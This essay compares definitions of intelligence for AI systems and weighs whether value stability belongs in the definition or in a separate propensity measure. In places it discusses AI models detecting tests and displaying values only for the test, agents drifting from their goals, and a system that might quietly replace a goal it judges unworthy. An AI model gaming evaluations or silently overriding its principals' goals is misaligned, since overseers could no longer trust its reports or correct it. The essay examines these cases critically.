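The thermostat and the chess engine cause little disagreement. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, who think that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary but that some cases are clear. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however fast it calculates. A chess engine doesn't have it either.

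In the chatbot's case, the psychometric definition departs from how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". People know that someone can be very good at exams and hopeless in an emergency, so they would treat a top score as evidence of intelligence rather than as intelligence itself.

The value-sustaining definition fits the other three cases less well. People don't usually call a brilliant colleague unintelligent for forgetting what the project was for, and they call a successful swindler clever. They might trust the medicine assistant more than either of them, but they would call it dependable, not bright. In each case, ordinary English already has a separate word for the quality that the definition adds.

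If the drifting agent lost its purpose because it couldn't keep track of a long task, most people would count that against its intelligence, since the failure looks like poor memory. They probably wouldn't if it remembered the purpose but stopped caring about it. An outside observer may find it hard to tell which has happened.

### How the definitions do on Carnap's criteria

The action-based definition, then, is the closest of the three to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". Its worst result is that it counts a thermostat as slightly intelligent, which is no more of a problem than its result for the bacterium.

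For people, the psychometric definition is the most exact, because a test manual fixes every step from the answers to the IQ score. The arithmetic is just as exact for machines, but nobody knows whether the score means the same thing. The action-based definition has an exact formula, but its rankings depend on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. The value-sustaining definition is the least exact, because anyone applying it has to decide whose values count, what "sustain" means and when a changed value is still the same value. Two careful researchers could answer those questions differently and disagree about every agent in the table.

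Fruitfulness is harder to judge. IQ scores have proved fruitful for people but not yet for machines. The action-based definition has helped engineers design agents and has led to tests such as ARC-AGI-3. A defender of the value-sustaining definition could cite productive research on goal drift, but that research didn't depend on counting steadiness as part of intelligence.

The definition "choosing actions that can be expected to achieve one's goals" is simple enough to fit in a line. A value-sustaining definition needs several extra conditions to avoid counting a thermostat as intelligent. But the definitions differ too much on the other criteria for simplicity to be the deciding factor.

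### What is the definition for?

A buyer can compare two models by giving both the same unpublished tests. This uses the methods of psychometrics without the IQ scale, and it works best when one model does at least as well as the other on every test. The comparison doesn't need human norms because it doesn't rank either model among people.

The action-based definition is better suited to forecasting what a model could do, because forecasters care about situations that no test has covered. It leads them to consider how the model learns, what tools it has and how much a new problem differs from earlier ones. It also applies whether the model is used by a fraudster or a hospital.

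Someone deciding whether to leave a system alone with a month's work needs to know whether it will still be pursuing the same purpose at the end. The value-sustaining definition covers this, while the other two can easily leave it out. But a steady purpose isn't enough for trust either, because the medicine assistant could keep its purpose and still misdiagnose a patient's rare illness.

### The case for building values in

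People aim at what they measure, and *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes how tests have steered the development of AI. Programs that recognise objects in pictures rely much more on texture and much less on shape than people do. The standard tests didn't penalise this, so developers had little reason to change it. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, once a popular test of language understanding, involved matching sequences of text. This may have favoured one type of model and led researchers to neglect others.

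"Intelligent" is also a word of praise, and companies compete to have the most intelligent model. If the word covers only problem-solving, a company gets no credit in the headline score for making its model's values steadier. Including steadiness in the definition would give every competitor a reason to work on it.

This argument gets stronger as tasks get longer. An agent solving a five-minute puzzle has little time to lose its purpose, but one that runs a water supply for a year can achieve year-long goals only if it keeps pursuing them. A definition that leaves out steadiness would therefore omit something an agent needs to succeed at long tasks.

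However, the marathon comparison supports longer tests as much as it supports a new definition, since models that drift from a goal set from outside already score worse on a long test. The argument about incentives works only if companies can't raise the score without making their models' values steadier. If good values counted towards a score that developers wanted to raise, developers would have a reason to train models to display those values in tests, and models can often detect when they are being tested.

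### The case against

A definition that requires good values would give the fraud agent a low score, though it can outwit a bank. Suppose someone rates ability and values from 0 to 100 and multiplies them:

fraud agent: 90 × 10 / 100 = 9

medicine assistant: 30 × 90 / 100 = 27

A bank manager who saw only the results would think the medicine assistant was more formidable than the fraud agent. Averaging the ratings instead gives the fraud agent 50, the same as a mediocre system with mediocre values. Either way, a single total hides what the bank most needs to know, and the error is largest for the systems that could do the most harm.

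Defenders can avoid this by measuring only how steadily a system sustains its values, not whether those values are good. The fraud agent then gets a high score that matches its abilities. But defenders must then give up the hope that more intelligent systems would be better ones, since a steady fraudster does more damage than one who loses interest. The change also brings the definition close to the action-based one, as the forest example did.

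The objection seems decisive against including good values in the definition of intelligence. It is weaker against including only steadiness in holding values, and whether to include that depends on whether there is a better place to record it.

### Two measures instead of one

One alternative is to measure what a system can do (its capabilities) separately from what it tends to do (its propensities). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for treating them differently. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability, but too much of a propensity can be as bad as too little.

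Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50% and $500 with a probability of 1%. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the middle one is best. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though both may be able to do the sums. Each task therefore has a band of suitable levels, and the chance of success is

P = A × L(a × (level − lower limit)) × L(a × (upper limit − level))

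where L is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and A makes the chance 100% in the middle of the band. If the limits are −3 and 1 and *a* is about 1.65, an agent at −1 is certain to succeed, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time and one at 3 only 4% of the time. If the upper limit is infinitely high, the formula turns into the ordinary one for capability.

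No single level of caution suits both a surgeon's assistant and a program that looks for new mathematical conjectures. This is another reason not to include values in a scale of intelligence, on which a higher score is supposed to be better.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will answer correctly. They varied how ready the models were to answer beyond their knowledge on 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied. Adding propensities to the predictions usually raised accuracy by 0.02 or 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six ordinary tests, adding them brought no clear gain when the prediction method had trained on questions from the same tests, and a gain of 0.019 when it had not. These improvements are modest, though the group expects propensities to matter more in long tasks, which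 it hasn't tested.

They also found that instructions could shift most models' propensities a long way in either direction. A single measurement therefore shows how a model behaves under one set of instructions. Measuring stability requires repeating the test under pressure and over time.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities. Ten are values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including benevolence, security and power. A language model wrote the test items, each with an intended band of suitable levels, and another model judged the band for each item without seeing the intended one. The second model matched both limits exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level on both for 83.2%. That is reasonable for a first version, but it tests only whether two models interpret the items alike. The paper doesn't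 use the items to measure any AI system's values.

A worked example shows what a second number adds. Suppose a capable agent does 95% of its jobs well but has a 2% chance each day of losing its purpose for good. A weaker one does 60% of its jobs well and has a 0.1% chance. The chance that each will do a given job well, and for the right purpose, is

day 1: 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 93% for the capable agent; 0.60 × 0.999 ≈ 60% for the weaker one

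day 60: 0.95 × 0.98^60 ≈ 28% for the capable agent; 0.60 × 0.999^60 ≈ 57% for the weaker one

The weaker agent overtakes the capable one after about 24 days. No single score could rank them for both a day's work and two months' work, but anyone with both numbers can calculate which agent suits a given task.

The two measures aren't completely independent. A model that attempts very little will seldom break a rule, so a tester should compare steadiness on tasks the models can do. Companies may also advertise the first number and play down the second. Still, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li describe a precedent in HELM, a set of tests for language models that reports several measures alongside accuracy, partly so that nobody treats them as less important. HELM checks how well models detect abusive language without redefining accuracy to include it.

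For artificial systems, the action-based definition together with a separate measure of value stability does everything the value-sustaining definition was meant to do, without underrating the fraud agent. Two other recent proposals try to improve the action-based definition itself.

### Prediction and benefit

Chen defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The first part excludes benefiting by luck, and the second excludes a weather forecasting system, which predicts well but does nothing with its forecasts. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves olive presses cheaply and rents them out at harvest time. They predict equally well, but Chen counts the second person as more intelligent because she benefits more from her prediction.

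Chen would test a laundry robot in a simulated world by asking it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then checking how wet they were at the end. This distinguishes a robot that misjudges the weather from one that foresees the rain but leaves the clothes outside. Both robots could get the same score if only the results were measured, so the proposal is useful for finding out what to fix.

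This definition is less useful for ranking agents. Chen gives no rule for comparing an agent that predicts better with one that benefits more, and also says that someone who thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent even if their predictions are inaccurate. "Benefit" depends on what the agent values, which can include its family's welfare. Those values don't have to be good, so the fraud agent qualifies. They don't have to be stable either, because an agent that changes its values can go on benefiting by the new ones. The definition is best seen as a version of the action-based definition that specifies how the agent has to succeed.

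Chen concludes that the AI agents now in commercial use can't count as intelligent because they react to inputs but don't run through possible futures unprompted, and they have no concept of their own benefit. The claim about prediction has become harder to defend since January 2026, as GPT-6 Astra's programs for modelling the patrols in ARC-AGI-3 show. The claim about benefit is closer to Thompson's view that nothing matters to a machine, and game scores can't refute it.

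### Should general intelligence include questioning its goals?

Geudens (2026), in *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, argues that a system can't be generally intelligent if it can't examine its most important assumptions. He says it needs *epistemic generality*, the ability to find and correct errors in its own picture of the world. It also needs *normative generality*, the ability to re-examine the goals it has been given and recognise when one is incoherent, destructive, based on a falsehood or not worth pursuing. He calls systems without these abilities "alarmingly capable idiots", because they could improve every step of a plan without checking whether the plan makes sense. Geudens distrusts governments and large companies as judges of what AI should value, and wants a test of whether a machine can tell its makers that their goals are foolish.

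The proposal resembles Müller and Cannon's account of general intelligence. It explains why the assistant who saw the point of the clinic's waiting list seemed brighter than the one who turned patients away. It is almost the opposite of defining intelligence as keeping the same values. A system with normative generality might decide that its users' purpose was unworthy.

Parts of normative generality are testable. An examiner could give a system two contradictory goals, or one that rests on a false belief, and see whether it notices. To test whether it recognises an "unworthy" goal, the examiner would also need a moral standard to mark the answer. A paperclip maximiser could re-examine its goal thoroughly and still want paperclips. If that counts as a pass, the requirement doesn't protect anyone from the system. Failing it for giving the wrong answer would make good values part of the definition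 again, and the definition would again underrate dangerous systems.

Objecting to a goal also differs from abandoning it. An engineer who recognizes that the water company's target is misguided could tell the company and wait for a decision, or quietly substitute a better target. Both responses show the insight that Geudens wants, but an engineer who chooses the second is much harder to trust. A test of normative generality could reward the first without encouraging the second, but only if testers measured what the system did after recognizing that a goal was misguided.

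### One intelligence or many?

These proposals all aim for one definition, but some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides of this disagreement realists and pluralists. Realists hold that a single process underlies all intelligence, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to a body and its surroundings, with no common scale for comparing them.

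A desert ant, for example, tracks how far and in which direction it has walked, and uses this to head straight home across featureless ground. The method would work badly in a forest, where obstacles get in the way and landmarks are more helpful. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a route under uncertainty, in different ways. A pluralist replies that "finding a route" is an observer's description, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

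Realists and pluralists read the same evidence differently. If larger models improve at many tasks together, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see better performance on tests that people chose. Realists tend to worry about a superintelligence that could do everything, and pluralists about harm in particular settings, such as biased decisions in criminal courts. Oldenburg and colleagues stress that many researchers are in between. Someone can believe in a single underlying process and still test one ability at a time, because no good universal test exists. Some of the labels Oldenburg and colleagues assign are debatable for this reason. For example, they put ARC on the realist side, although Chollet rejects a single scale for all possible minds.

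The main objection to pluralism is that if every strategy that works in its own setting is intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that pluralists may get more use out of other properties, such as how dangerous an agent is to others or how efficient it is in its surroundings. This is a real problem for anyone who wants a theory of intelligence, but a much smaller one for a regulator or a buyer, because danger and efficiency are closer to what they want to know.

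Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities supports a moderate pluralism. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) for *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, also rejects a single scale. He thinks arguments about intelligence hide other arguments worth having, as Mitchell and Russell's partly did.

Pluralists about abilities may be right that intelligence consists of several separate abilities, such as navigating and reasoning, but it doesn't follow that values are part of it, because neither of those abilities is a value. A different kind of pluralist could keep all three definitions and give each its own name, as Carnap did with two concepts of probability. The names could be "test performance", "effectiveness" and "steadiness of purpose", which are each harder to misunderstand than "intelligence".

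### Values in the choice of definition

Some critics argue that no definition of intelligence is free of values. This claim is separate from the value-sustaining definition, though it can sound like support for it.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, like "open-minded" or "healthy". They find that values enter at several points when people make a test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed theirs in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, and that purpose helped determine what went into it. Psychologists check IQ scores against education, jobs and health because people care about those outcomes. Using a test can also help cause the outcomes it seems to predict, for example if a school gives fewer resources to pupils with low scores and those pupils do worse later as a result.

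Definitions of AGI involve similar choices. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition gained practical importance in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion to support building AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. *Unsocial Intelligence* notes that the definition treats other work as less important, which would include looking after one's own children. It compares other proposed tests, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million within months, or walking into an ordinary American home and making coffee. Only the second requires a body, and leaving out physical tasks reflects a view about which work matters. Even a framework that began as a neutral common language for comparing systems went on to include the argument that tests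 should cover things people value besides money. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list the presumption of neutrality as one of six traps that talk of AGI makes worse.

The critics are right that values guide the choice of what to measure, but that doesn't mean the thing measured consists in having values. Doctors measure blood pressure because people want to live longer, and they set the threshold for treatment partly by weighing the risk of stroke against the side effects of drugs. Blood pressure is still a physical force in the arteries, and dishonest people can have healthy blood pressure.

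Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves keep a limited role for neutrality. Once researchers have chosen the tasks and the standards of evidence, they say, only considerations that bear on the truth should decide what the results show. A researcher measuring how well agents act in new situations shouldn't mark the fraud agent down just because fraud is wrong. Likewise, a researcher who studies steadiness and admires the medicine assistant still has to report the week it missed the pills.
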